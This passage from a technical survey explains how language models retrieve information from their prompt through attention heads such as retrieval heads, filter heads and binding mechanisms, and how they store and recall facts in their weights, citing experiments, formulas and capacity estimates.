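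The researchers average this score over a small set of questions whose relevant passages they know, without needing the answers. They used either 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, or 128 from Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches. They kept the top 16 heads in models below 10 billion parameters and the top 32 in Llama-3.1-70B, and named them QRHeads, for query-focused retrieval heads. The exact choice of questions matters little, since the top 64 heads from three separate samples of 128 questions had at least 50 heads in common.

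In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 QRHeads were also among the top 32 copying heads. Two random sets of that size would share about one, so the groups are related but mostly different. Masking the 32 QRHeads made the model fail almost every needle test, while masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is surprising because the needle test is a copying task, and the researchers had used it to select the copying heads, whereas they had selected the QRHeads using chat histories. How often a head copies therefore seems to be a poor guide to its importance, even in copying tasks. The researchers say they can't fully explain why QRHeads work so well.

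### Searching with a model's own attention

The same score can rank passages. The researchers put all the passages in the prompt, followed by the question, and average the selected heads' attention from the question to each passage. Some passages attract attention whatever the question is, so they run the prompt again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract each passage's second score from its first. They then put the highest-scoring passages into a new, shorter prompt. This is retrieval-augmented generation in which the language model does its own retrieval, although it must first process every passage it ranks.

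With Llama-3.1-8B, the top five results contained 85.6% of the relevant messages in LongMemEval's chat histories. Stella, a strong dense retriever, found 63.9%, and BM25 found 57.5%. Averaging over all the model's heads instead of the best 16 found 78.2%. The model was also more than 10% more accurate when it answered from the selected passages instead of the full history. The gain was similar on CLIPPER, a benchmark in which models check claims about whole books.

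Models could not always use the evidence they found. On CLIPPER, the heads of the small Llama-3.2-3B found 94.6% of the relevant chapters, close to the 98.2% found by Llama-3.1-70B's heads. But the small model judged only 24.4% of the claims correctly, compared with 74.1% for the large one. A small model might therefore do the searching for a large one.

The researchers also tested QRHeads as a reranker on 11 collections from the BEIR search benchmark. BM25 supplied 200 passages for each question, and each method reordered them. The scores below are averages of nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

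| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, unchanged | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Attention from all heads | 42.8 | 48.5 | 47.1 |
| Model writes out a ranking, a few passages at a time | 43.6 | 46.3 | 51.9 |
| Attention from QRHeads | 44.2 | 49.7 | 50.1 |

The gains over BM25 are large, but those over other rerankers are modest. A far smaller model trained for reranking scored 48.0. Having the 70-billion-parameter model write out its rankings worked better than reading its attention, but writing them out took over 200 model calls per question. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) still builds on QRHeads and takes its rankings directly from attention.

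Most of the improvement over copying heads on BEIR comes from QRscore, and a little comes from choosing heads with more realistic questions. With the passages shuffled, copying heads scored 43.4, heads chosen by QRscore on the same artificial needle test scored 46.8, and heads chosen by QRscore on Natural Questions scored 47.5.

QRscore rewards attention to the right passage without penalising attention to the wrong ones. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) proves that a head can score higher than another yet be worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. For example, a head that gives 0.30 of its attention to the right passage and 0.29 to a distractor scores higher than one that gives them 0.20 and 0.02, although the second is much more useful for ranking.

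Attention to the right passage also doesn't prove that a head contributes to the answer. Gema and colleagues score heads by how much their output contributes to the answer, and they also tested a version of their method that scores heads by attention instead. On questions that share few words with the evidence, Qwen3-8B scored 0.148 when they masked the 50 heads chosen by attention, and zero when they masked those chosen by the original method. In Gemma-3-27B, however, masking the heads chosen by attention did more damage. Attention is therefore useful for finding the heads that matter, but less reliable.

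### How the active heads change from token to token

Both the copying score and QRscore produce a fixed list of heads. Lin and colleagues tested whether the same heads are active at every step. They used a needle test with a random string of characters as the answer and applied the two copying conditions separately to each token the model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, with a standard deviation of almost 8. Over the whole experiment, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The sets for consecutive tokens had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.28. Two sets of 13 heads with that similarity would share about six.

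The researchers then compared the effects of masking three sets of heads. The changing set contained whichever heads were copying at each step, the fixed set contained the same average number of heads from the top of the overall ranking, and the third set contained random heads. Masking the changing set caused failure at almost every text length and needle position, while masking the fixed or random heads caused failure at only some of them. They found the same order on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. There they measured the share of attention going to the supporting facts, excluding attention to the first tokens and to nearby text.

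This comparison favours the changing set, which by design contains the heads already copying the right token. The active heads also seem to come from a fairly stable pool of heads that can retrieve, with each token using some of them. About 12 of the 13 active heads were usually among the top 100 in the overall ranking. Lin and colleagues took the Jaccard similarity of only 0.124 between these two sets as evidence against a stable pool, but the highest possible similarity between sets of 13 and 100 is 0.13. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) likewise found that each head's retrieval score stayed highly consistent across documents in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters.

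To test whether the changes matter, Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's internal state. At steps where the model needed information, the top five predicted heads determined which parts of the prompt it could use. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer to 45.6% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 39.8% using five fixed heads and 27.2% using random ones. In Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better (42.8% against 38.4%), and in the other three models the predicted heads led by less than two points. A fixed list is therefore often good enough, even though it misses some of the changes from step to step.

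### Amplifying what the heads find

A head can also find the right passage when the rest of the model fails to use it properly. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a task called Path Traversal, in which the prompt lists the connections between points in a network and the model must follow a route by repeatedly looking up the next connection. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% in short prompts to about 20% at 32,000 tokens. Its QRHeads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5% at most steps, but the attention on it had fallen sharply, diluted by the extra tokens.

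Their method, DySCO, uses the QRHeads' ranking to correct this. For each new token, it works as follows.

1. The software runs the model only as far as the middle layers, where the QRHeads are, and averages their attention $\alpha_t^{(h)}$ to get a relevance score for every earlier token. It blends this with the scores from the previous step:

$$r_t = \gamma\, r_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\alpha_t^{(h)}$$

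where $H$ is the set of QRHeads and $\gamma$ is 0.4.

2. It selects the highest-scoring tokens until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total relevance, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
3. It runs the whole model, adding $\log \beta$ to the match scores of the selected tokens in every head, with $\beta$ greater than 1.

Adding $\log \beta$ to a token's score multiplies its weight by $\beta$ before softmax divides by the total. If one matching token scores 4 and a thousand others score 0, setting $\beta$ to 2 for the match raises its share from about 5% to about 10%.

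At 16,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score on Path Traversal from 19 to 33 and Qwen3-32B's from 32 to 46. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B improved from 21 to 33, but Qwen3-8B only from 1 to 2. On LongBench v2, which asks multi-step questions about real documents, Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points at 128,000 tokens.

At 64,000 tokens on LongBench v2, Qwen3-8B scored 43.4 normally, 51.2 with DySCO and 47.0 when random heads replaced the QRHeads in ranking tokens. Nearly half the gain therefore didn't depend on choosing the right heads. On Path Traversal, which needs an exact lookup at each step, random heads raised the score only from 19 to 20. Amplifying the same tokens throughout the answer raised it to 23, compared with 33 when DySCO reselected them at each step. The relevant text changes as the model works, which may partly explain why the active heads change too.

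DySCO makes generation about 1.7 times slower. Ye and colleagues compared DySCO with a system that used Stella to select parts of the document for the prompt. On LongBench v2, DySCO did better with Qwen3-8B and about equally well with Llama-3.1-8B. This is some evidence that better use of attention can replace a search step, at least when the whole document fits in the prompt.

### A patching experiment from start to finish

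Masking and attention scores reveal little about why a head attends to one token rather than another. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to study how Llama-3.3-70B picks the item in a list that meets a condition. One of their prompts lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", asks for the fruit and ends with "Answer:". At the final colon, some heads in the middle layers attend to the fruit. The researchers hypothesized that such a head's query encodes the condition "is a fruit", while each item's key encodes what kind of thing the item is. They tested this in the following steps, shown here with an invented second list.

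1. They run the model on the prompt above, called the source, and save the head's query vector at the final colon.
2. They run the model on a destination prompt with different items and a different condition. Suppose it lists "Van, Temple, Knife, Cherry" and asks for the vehicle. The head attends to "Van", and the model answers "Van".
3. They run the destination prompt again, replacing the head's query with the saved one. The head now attends to "Cherry". If the saved query had encoded the answer's place in the source list, which was second, the head would have attended to "Temple".
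4. Patching one head often leaves the model's answer unchanged, because the other heads are still searching for a vehicle. The researchers therefore give every head a switch that decides whether to patch it. Using 1,024 pairs of prompts, they train the switches to make the model choose the destination's fruit while patching as few heads as possible. This selects 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, which they call filter heads.
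5. They patch all 79 heads together in 512 pairs of prompts and record how often the model prefers "Cherry" to every other item. It does so 86.3% of the time.
6. Finally, they repeat the patch and also swap the keys of "Cherry" and an unrelated item such as "Knife". The model now chooses the unrelated item 78.3% of the time.

Together, steps 5 and 6 support both parts of the hypothesis. In the controls, patching 79 random heads or 79 token-level induction heads never redirected the answer, and patching concept-level induction heads did so only 8% of the time. Patching the filter heads still worked 80% of the time when the source list contained no fruit, so the query carried the condition rather than a particular answer. On questions the model had previously answered correctly, masking the filter heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while masking random heads left it at 99.6%. The filter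 heads are therefore sufficient to change the selection and, for this task, largely necessary.

The filter heads are also fairly general. Heads chosen using types of object succeeded 83.6% of the time with people's professions and 50.4% with nationalities. They almost never worked for rhymes (4.1%), which depend on sound instead of meaning. Masking a separate set of filter heads, chosen for counting, reduced accuracy only to 89.8%, so the model must have another way to count matching items.

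The order of the prompt matters more than the task. When the question came before the list, patching the queries had almost no effect. With the question first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result in the residual stream at that item. To test this, the researchers replaced the internal states at each item with states from a neutral text that mentioned the same item. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last. An index built before any question arrives, as in *HeadMem*, can't contain these stored results, so searching it requires matching a query against general descriptions of the text.

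### Finding the other half of a pair

Filter heads select an item by its own properties, but many questions depend on how the text links two items, such as a person and the dish they ordered. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examined how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve one item of such a pair when given the other, and distinguished three mechanisms. If the question is what Ann ordered and she is in the second pair, a positional mechanism looks for the second pair, a lexical mechanism looks for the pair containing "Ann", and a reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer's token.

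A model needs the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes before the word used to look it up. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so nothing stored at "Tim" can record the link. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model must first find "tea" and retrieve a pointer to "Tim" stored there.

The researchers separated the three mechanisms by patching between two prompts that arrange the same words differently, so that each mechanism would produce a different result. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the second run into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

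| What the copied state encodes | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair containing "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

Another possible explanation for the last mechanism in this test is that the copied state already contained the answer "pie". To check, the researchers changed "pie" in the second prompt to "cod", which the first prompt doesn't mention. The model did not answer "cod" until they copied the state from one layer later. The earlier state must have held a pointer to the answer, and the first prompt had no "cod" for it to point to.

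Earlier studies had mostly tested two or three pairs and concluded that models retrieve by position. With 20 groups of linked items, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position controlled the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2b, and many others came from neighbouring groups, as if the model knew roughly where to look. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more exact there. To see how the three combine, the researchers fitted a simple formula for the score of the candidate in group $i$:

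$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the weights $w$ set the strength of each mechanism. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, while the other two terms each favour a single group. The formula scored 0.95 for how closely it matched the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical predictions. Position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50).

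When the researchers lengthened the text by adding 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt.

### One mechanism or several

The term "retrieval head" covers several mechanisms. Like all attention heads, these heads match a query against keys, but they differ in what the query specifies (a repeated token, a condition such as "is a fruit", or a link to another word) and in what they write after finding a match. The best evidence for this is the failure of induction heads in the filter-head experiment, because the experiment compares what the heads do rather than how they score.

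Researchers also use different measurements to decide which heads to call retrieval heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) calls a head a retrieval head if the correct answer is among the ten tokens its output most favours, regardless of where the head attends. In vision-language models, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) compared the 100 heads that attend most to the right image with the 100 that write the most recoverable information about it. Depending on the model, only 35 to 47 heads were in both groups.

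The mechanisms overlap, however. The heads that Gema and colleagues selected for answering questions that share no words with the relevant text also mattered for literal needle tests in five of six models. *HeadMem* found that, in Llama and Mistral, the heads it selected for searching a text behaved much like induction heads. Filter heads and QRHeads may also overlap, since both sit mainly in the middle layers and direct attention to what the question asks for. This remains open because Sharma and colleagues did not include QRHeads in their comparison. Patching the QRHeads' queries in the same way would test it directly.

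The distinction matters for systems that save memory by keeping the full KV cache only for retrieval heads. If a developer chooses those heads by how often they copy, the system could pass every needle test but discard part of the cache for the heads it needs to answer the tenant's question about the lease.

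## How models recall facts stored in their weights

A model given "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" continues with "basketball". That word isn't in the prompt, so attention can't have copied it from there. The model learned the link between Bryant and basketball in training and stored it somewhere in its parameters. Researchers studying this kind of recall divide such a fact into a subject (Kobe Bryant), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball). Their experiments have mostly used questions with one-word answers.

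### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

In 2021 Mor Geva and three co-authors proposed that a feed-forward layer performs a lookup much like attention's, except that training fixes its keys and values. Their reading comes from rewriting the layer's two matrix multiplications as a sum:

$$m = W_F\,\sigma(W_I h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $k_i$ is row $i$ of the first matrix and $v_i$ is column $i$ of the second. Each $k_i$ acts as a key and $v_i$ as its value. Suppose that at "Bryant" $k_1$ matches with a strength of 2.1, $k_2$ with 0.8 and the rest with zero. The layer then adds $2.1\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2$ to the residual stream. If $v_1$ points towards "basketball", the layer has supplied a fact that isn't in the prompt.

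Attention computes new keys and values for every prompt, whereas a feed-forward layer's keys and values stay the same until someone retrains or edits the model. Feed-forward layers also don't use a softmax, so their keys don't compete and a layer can return several values at full strength, or almost nothing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 has 48 of these layers with 6,400 key-value pairs each, or about 307,000 pairs in all. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) summarises later findings that the keys match recurring patterns in text and the values promote particular concepts in the output.

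The formula fits any layer of this shape, so it is not evidence that the values are facts. Testing whether they are requires experiments on working models.

### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known of these experiments, causal tracing, in 2022. It uses three runs of the model:

1. The experimenter runs the prompt normally and saves every internal state.
2. The experimenter runs it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Kobe Bryant", so that the model no longer answers "basketball".
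3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores one saved state, at one position and layer, and measures how much of the probability of "basketball" returns.

Many of the states that restored the answer were at the last token of the subject, and the feed-forward layers there contributed heavily to producing them. Meng and colleagues then changed single facts by editing the weights of one such layer. Tracing tests whether restoring a state is enough to recover the answer, so it can't show that the model has no other way to reach it.

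### Recall in three steps

Causal tracing locates useful information but doesn't show how it gets to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed that route in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which it completed correctly. For the Bryant prompt, their account has three steps:

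1. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about Bryant to the residual stream at "Bryant", the last token of the name. The relation comes later in the prompt, so the model can't yet know which fact it will need.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "plays the sport of", to the last position.
3. In later layers, heads at the last position attend to "Bryant" and bring back the attribute that fits the relation.

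To test this, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens by setting those match scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. They blocked it across nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information could otherwise pass through an adjacent layer. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject does, even when the prompt states the relation first.

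For the first step, the researchers converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into scores for every token in the vocabulary. In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens matched Wikipedia passages about the subject. The list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers cut the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

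The third step is less uniform. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position pointed most strongly to the word the model then predicted. Blocking the subject's tokens reduced this to 30.2%. The correct attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's own vector favoured, so the heads had to select it from many others. Some heads also seem to store facts themselves, rather than only moving facts stored in feed-forward layers. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the predicted word in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, there was a head whose OV circuit links the subject's name to the attribute even without the enriched vector.

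*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) confirmed in four newer models, among them Llama-3-8B, that the last position's state carries the relation a prompt asks about before it carries the entity. Agarwal patched this state from one prompt into another. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor prompt asks for the language of Japan. Patching in the middle layers usually makes the model answer "French", because the state carries the relation but not yet the country. In late layers the answer becomes "Japanese". The patched relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the patched country did. This gap ranged from 4 to 20 layers under other thresholds for how often a patch must work to count, but the order never reversed. Patching the state at the country's own token changed the answer 90 to 100% of the time in early layers, so the information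 was present there from the start and only reached the last position later.

In a rival account, the lookup happens at the last position. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that attention heads carry the word "France" to that position unchanged and that a deep feed-forward layer then turns it into "Paris". In GPT-2 small, "France" becomes prominent at the last position in layer 9, and "Paris" overtakes it in layer 10. However, one of the two heads most responsible already maps some countries to their capitals, so attention also does part of the conversion. Each account can be right for different facts. Geva and colleagues found that feed-forward layers at the last position pointed to the final answer in 31.3% of prompts, less than half as often as attention.

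### Several weak guesses that add up

In the three-step account, the relation acts as a query that picks one attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the selection in Pythia-2.8b is cruder. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each head adds to the logit of each word, and how much of that comes from the subject's tokens or the relation's. This revealed three kinds of head:

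- Subject heads read from the subject and promote facts about it, whatever the question. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads read from the relation and promote many words of the right type, such as "tennis", "golf" and "basketball", whoever the athlete is.
- Mixed heads do both.

Feed-forward layers at the last position mostly behave like relation heads. A small example with invented numbers shows that none of these components needs to identify the answer.

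| Next word | Added by a subject head | Added by a relation head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| NBA | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| tennis | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The subject head can't separate "basketball" from "NBA", and the relation head can't separate "basketball" from "tennis". If these are the only candidates, adding the two heads' outputs gives "basketball" 84% of the probability after softmax. The same addition explains why the runners-up in the model's real predictions tend to be other facts about the subject or other words of the right type.

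When Chughtai and colleagues patched the relation heads, the model's performance didn't fall on average, which is consistent with these heads ignoring the subject. But they used a small set of prompts written by hand, and they saw signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) also found contributions that add up, in four open models recalling facts that change over time, where the prompt names a year. In one route, the year changes the information the model stores at the subject's last token, and heads then read the answer from there. In the other, the last position reads the year directly, and feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for the right answer. For most questions, the models used both routes and their effects were additive.

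### Answers stored in the embeddings

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer can store facts in its subject embeddings, whereas all the accounts above place them in feed-forward or attention weights. A subject's embedding can hold all the answers about that subject at once, and the feed-forward layer then only has to select the right one.

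Their construction gives every possible answer a code, a list of 1s and −1s. The subject's embedding consists of one block for each relation, and each block holds the code of that relation's answer. With codes of length two, Bryant's embedding might be $(1,-1)$ for his sport, $(-1,-1)$ for his country and $(1,1)$ for his team, followed by a zero. The embedding of relation number $j$ is all zeros except for the number $j$ at the end. Attention adds the two embeddings together, and the feed-forward layer computes

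$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\Big(\big[v_\ell - 2|\ell-j|\big]_+ - \big[-v_\ell - 2|\ell-j|\big]_+\Big)$$

where $R$ is the number of relations, $v_\ell$ is block $\ell$, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For the requested block, $\ell = j$, nothing is subtracted and the formula returns $v_j$ exactly. Every other block loses at least 2 from entries that are at most 1 in size, so both brackets are negative and it vanishes. The layer contains no facts about Bryant or anyone else.

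Codes for $N$ different answers need to be only $6\log_2 N$ long to remain easy to tell apart. The theorem follows: a one-layer transformer can recall every fact about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations with embeddings of length

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

For $N = 4{,}096$ subjects and $R = 8$ relations, or 32,768 facts, $\log_2 N$ is 12 and $d$ is 577. For about a million subjects ($2^{20}$), $d$ is only 961. The feed-forward layer also grows only with $R \log N$. But if the embeddings are random and fixed, the attention or feed-forward parameters must grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

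The saving is easy to overstate because the facts still take up space in the embedding table, which holds about 2.4 million numbers for 4,096 subjects and about a billion for a million subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues say the total number of parameters is similar to that of other methods. The advantage is that looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, however large the table.

### Swapping in new facts

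A construction shows that a solution is possible, but training might find a different one. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With embeddings of length 128, the models memorised all the facts for up to 16 relations. The theorem's formula gives a much greater length, 1,153, for 16 relations. When the researchers froze the input embeddings at random values, the models needed a length of 512 to memorise 16 relations.

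Their most direct test of the feed-forward layer's role went as follows:

1. They trained a model and fitted a linear map for each relation that reads the answer from a subject's embedding.
2. They froze the whole model except for the subject embeddings.
3. They drew an entirely new set of random facts.
4. They used the maps from step 1 to calculate embeddings that would encode the new answers, and put these in place of the old ones without further training.

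The model answered a substantial share of the questions about the new facts correctly, whereas its accuracy should have been near chance if the feed-forward layer had stored the original facts. In models trained with random, fixed embeddings, the same procedure left accuracy near chance, so those models had stored their facts in their other weights. Where a model stores facts therefore depends on whether training can change its embeddings.

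The models' mistakes also support this. When the embeddings were slightly too short (length 48, 59% accuracy), 84% of wrong answers were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if the model had given Bryant's country when asked for his sport. Random guessing would produce this error 0.37% of the time. In models with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, this error made up 39% of mistakes.

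The setting is very far from a real language model, with one layer, meaningless relations, unrelated facts and a single token for each subject. A real tokenizer usually splits a name into several tokens, and "Kobe" also refers to other people and a city in Japan, so no single token's embedding could hold everything about Kobe Bryant. The model has to combine the tokens first. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2, only about 4% of the top 50 words for the average embedding of a subject's tokens were related to the subject, compared with nearly half in the later layers.

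Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the same structure in five real models with up to 14 billion parameters. A linear map could often read a person's attributes from the subject's last token. On a scale where 1 means that the right word always ranks first, the best layer scored 0.69 on average and the embeddings alone 0.44. The best layers were usually in the second half of the network. This fits well with Geva and colleagues' first step, because early feed-forward layers could build the vector of combined answers that the embedding table supplies in the toy model, and later layers would select from it. But the result shows only that the information is readable, and nobody has yet repeated the swapping experiment in a full-sized model.

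The theory helps explain why models do better when they write out intermediate steps. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of X?" in one pass, a model must either store the answers for all such combinations of relations in X's embedding or have a feed-forward layer wide enough to hold every fact. With 8 relations and three links, each subject has 512 combinations. If the model first writes the wife's name, it can look up her embedding and needs only single-link facts. In the experiments, small models that wrote out each step were almost always right even with four links and 16 relations, while those that answered in one pass did much worse.

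### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. Because they drew the facts at random, they could calculate how much information each one contained. A birthplace chosen from 200 cities takes $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits. Adding a birth date, university, subject of study and employer brings the total to about 47 bits per person, excluding the name. After seeing each fact about 1,000 times, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter and could use the facts to answer questions as well as recite the text.

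Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on random strings and measuring how far each model could compress them. Raising the precision of every parameter from 16 to 32 bits increased capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83. The two estimates measure different things, since a model that can complete a string need not be able to answer questions about its contents. For a model with 8 billion parameters they give these totals:

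| What the estimate covers | Bits per parameter | Total | In bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 16 billion bits | 2 GB |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 8 billion bits | 1 GB |
| Frequent facts, after rounding parameters to 4 bits | 0.7 | 5.6 billion bits | 0.7 GB |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 3.6 GB |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so in principle an 8-billion-parameter model could store it all. But developers train such models on far more text. Morris and colleagues cite one trained on 15 trillion tokens, which could store only about one bit per 500 tokens even at the higher estimate of bits per parameter.

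Junk text in the training data also uses up a model's capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts junk with one part useful biographies, the model stored one-twentieth as much about people whose biographies appeared 100 times in training as it did without the junk. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful text, like a website's name, raised this to half as much.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity by training too briefly. They showed models each fact up to 40,000 times and searched for the smallest one-layer model that could recall every fact in sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, they counted the embedding table separately, and in their experiments it grew with the number of facts.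 In this respect, their result resembles the geometric theorem. It is good evidence that the layers can stay small, but it doesn't show that a whole model can store exponentially more, because storing random facts takes at least as many bits as the facts contain.

Results from released models suggest that a model's factual knowledge still depends heavily on its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models from many developers 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models were no more accurate on these questions than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning.

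### Sources, corrections and rare facts

A passage from an external store comes with the document it belongs to. Weights keep no such record, because training adds the effects of billions of passages to the same parameters. A model can still name a source if asked, but without a search the reference is itself something it recalls, and it can be wrong in the same ways. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the title, authors, year, journal and identifier of nearly 9,000 of them. For the 16 models they analysed most closely, the following formula explained 60% of the variation in quality:

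$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Over the middle of the range, a topic with a tenth of the literature scored about 0.08 lower, while a Llama model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher. At these rates, a model would have to be more than ten times larger to score as well on a topic with a thousandth of the literature. The test was fairly lenient because the models could choose which references to give.

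Correcting a fact in an external store means replacing a passage, though the model may still answer from its weights. Correcting the weights is much harder, partly because a model can retrieve the same fact through different sets of layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, showed this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They sent Merkel's vector through only a few chosen layers and gave the skipped layers the states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. Most facts required several layers that weren't next to each other, and most had at least one alternative set, usually deeper and longer, that also worked.

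Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the best place to edit a fact is often not where causal tracing locates it. This may be because an edit can succeed at any step the fact passes through, wherever the model stores it. Deleting a fact is also difficult. Dinh and colleagues note that current methods for making a model forget something can't guarantee that it is gone, which matters if a person has a legal right to have their data erased.

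The remaining weakness is incomplete coverage. After training on "A is B", a model often can't recall A when given B. Chughtai and colleagues think the attention heads they describe partly explain this, since a circuit that reads A and promotes B doesn't also read B and promote A. A search index avoids this problem because the same passage contains both names. Models recall rare facts least reliably because those facts appear too seldom in training. Some newer designs add a separate lookup table to the model, but size alone has not solved the problem. In Li's test, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one real work of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. A word index finds a passage about such a person as easily as one about Kobe Bryant, provided that someone has added it to the collection.

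## When a supplied document contradicts the model's memory

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model has two candidate answers, "London" from the prompt and "Warsaw" from its weights. The same conflict can arise in a RAG system when it retrieves a document that is wrong or newer than the model's training data.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts of this kind to look for the attention heads that determine whether a model gives the prompt's answer or the memorised one. They paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts, and ran them on Pythia and GPT-2 models. These models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters, are now mainly of historical interest. Pythia-1.4b gave the prompt's city 26% of the time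 and the memorised capital 43% of the time. Most of its other answers repeated the country's name.

### Attributing the answer to one head

Researchers can calculate how far each head's output favours one word over another:

$$\Delta_h = \left(z_h W_O^h\right)\cdot\left(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}\right)$$

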